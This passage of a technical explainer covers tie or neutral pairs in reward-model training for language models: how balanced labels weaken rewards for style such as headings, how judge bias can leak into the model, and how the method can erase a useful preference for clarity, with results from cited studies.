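Without the neutral pairs, however, the win rate was still 51.7%, and the MT-Bench score was slightly higher (8.44 compared with 8.31). Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from the pairs in which one response answers the prompt and the other doesn't. These pairs also weaken a reward for style, because the winning response is often the plainer one.

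Neutral pairs have two weaknesses as a remedy for style. The reward model reads the prompt, so it could learn to ignore headings only when both responses are off-topic. The responses can also differ in more than style. If B and C appear under the *Hamlet* question, balanced labels train the model to score sound and faulty arithmetic equally there. *Selective Tie Learning* notes that neutral pairs can change the core weights as well as the style weights, so the theory of tie training doesn't cover them. The effect on the core weights might contribute to the lower Reasoning score, but Liu and colleagues did not report that score without neutral pairs.

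Later results are more favourable. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined neutral pairs with pairs in which a language model had improved or worsened one quality of a response, such as its accuracy. Their pairwise reward model built on Gemma-2-9B scored 94.4 on Reasoning, compared with 87.3 for their version of RRM and 85.9 for ordinary training. Because they used both kinds of pair, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the neutral ones.

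They did isolate them in another test, which compared several ways of making neutral pairs with using none:

- **Unrelated prompts:** two responses under a question that neither answers, as in RRM. This version had the best average on RewardBench.
- **Paraphrases:** a response and a rewritten version of it.
- **Matched content:** the preferred response and a rewrite of the rejected one that brings its content into line. This version did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's rankings survive changes such as paraphrasing that leave the meaning intact.

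Every version beat training without neutral pairs. Srivastava and colleagues warn that rewriting a response to change its style may also change its content, so a response and its paraphrase aren't always an equal-value pair. Using unrelated prompts requires no rewriting, which may be why it worked best on RewardBench.

### Recognising equal value

Except with unrelated prompts, someone has to decide whether two responses are equally good, and a judge swayed by style may get this wrong.

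Small random errors in matching tied responses do little harm. In one simulation, Moya and colleagues let tied responses differ slightly in their core features (variance 0.1) as well as in their spurious ones (variance 5). The weights on the spurious features still fell almost as predicted.

Consistent errors are more serious. Suppose a judge overrates any response with headings by one point of quality. The judge will call two responses equal when the one without headings is one point better. Training on these balanced labels pushes the two scores together, so the reward model learns the judge's bias and values headings as much as one point of quality.

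Tie training can't produce a better standard of quality than the one used to choose the ties. If a reviewer who checks every step of a proof chooses them, training can reduce the reward for features that impress only a reviewer who skims. But flaws that the careful reviewer also misses will remain, and so will any reward for hiding them.

A verifier makes the correctness part of this judgement much easier. A pair that passes is a natural candidate for a tie because both final answers are correct. But the verifier would also accept both A and D, even though D's reasoning is nonsense. Balanced labels on that pair would train the reward model to score sound and faulty reasoning equally, so the developer should check the reasoning before treating both-correct pairs as ties.

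### Training on the slightly better response instead

Few pairs are exactly equal, so a developer could ask which response is slightly better and train on the answer. This seems to waste less information than choosing by coin flip, and it would also weaken the reward for style if the better response had the more attractive style only half the time.

When two responses differ only slightly in quality, a small bias in the choices can teach the reward model as much about style as about quality. Suppose the responses in each pair differ by 0.1 in quality and by 1 in style, because one has headings and the other doesn't. Even if the judge always picks the better response, the first update raises the quality weight by only $0.05\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the chosen response has headings in 55% of the pairs, the style weight also rises by $0.05\eta$ on average.

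Judgements can easily split 55–45 in favour of responses with headings. Style often correlates with quality, so even perfect judgements may favour headings slightly. A judge's taste is also most likely to decide the comparison when two responses are close in quality. Comparing such responses carefully takes more work than recognising that they are about equal, and the benefit of labelling one as better approaches zero as the difference in quality does.

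The argument for balanced labels is weaker when the difference between two responses looks small but is easy to verify. Two proofs may differ only by one wrong sign, but the label should clearly favor the correct one. Balanced labels make sense only when the remaining difference in quality is too small to judge reliably.

A developer can also build pairs in which the better response has the less attractive style. Each of these pairs lowers the style weight more than a tie does, especially when that weight is small. But the developer has to know which style to target, and too many such pairs can make the reward model penalize it. The swapped labels in style-debiased DPO carry the same risk. Balanced labels stop changing the style weight once the score gap reaches zero, and they work on any style feature that differs within the ties, including ones the developer hasn't noticed.

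### Losing a useful preference for clarity

That breadth means random relabelling can also remove useful preferences. In the pencil problem, B's headings and explanations may help a ten-year-old. If annotators prefer B for that reason, the developer of a tutor would want to keep that preference.

If preferences ignore style, as Moya and colleagues assume, labelling equally correct pairs at random loses nothing. But if 70% of annotators and users prefer the clearer of two correct answers, randomly relabelling all such pairs reduces the weight on clarity from 0.85 to 0. Relabelling half of them leaves a weight of about 0.41, but it weakens the preference for clarity and any preference for empty decoration by the same proportion.

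The better solution is to count clarity as part of a response's value. A and B then differ in value for the tutor, so B keeps its label. The developer can still create ties by changing B in ways that don't help the pupil, such as adding emojis or an opening compliment. One reward model can serve both the tutor and the spreadsheet tool from earlier if the prompts make the purpose clear.

This requires the developer to decide which differences have value, and it protects less against style features the developer hasn't noticed. Ties that differ in many ways cover more of those features but are also more likely to include a difference that users care about.
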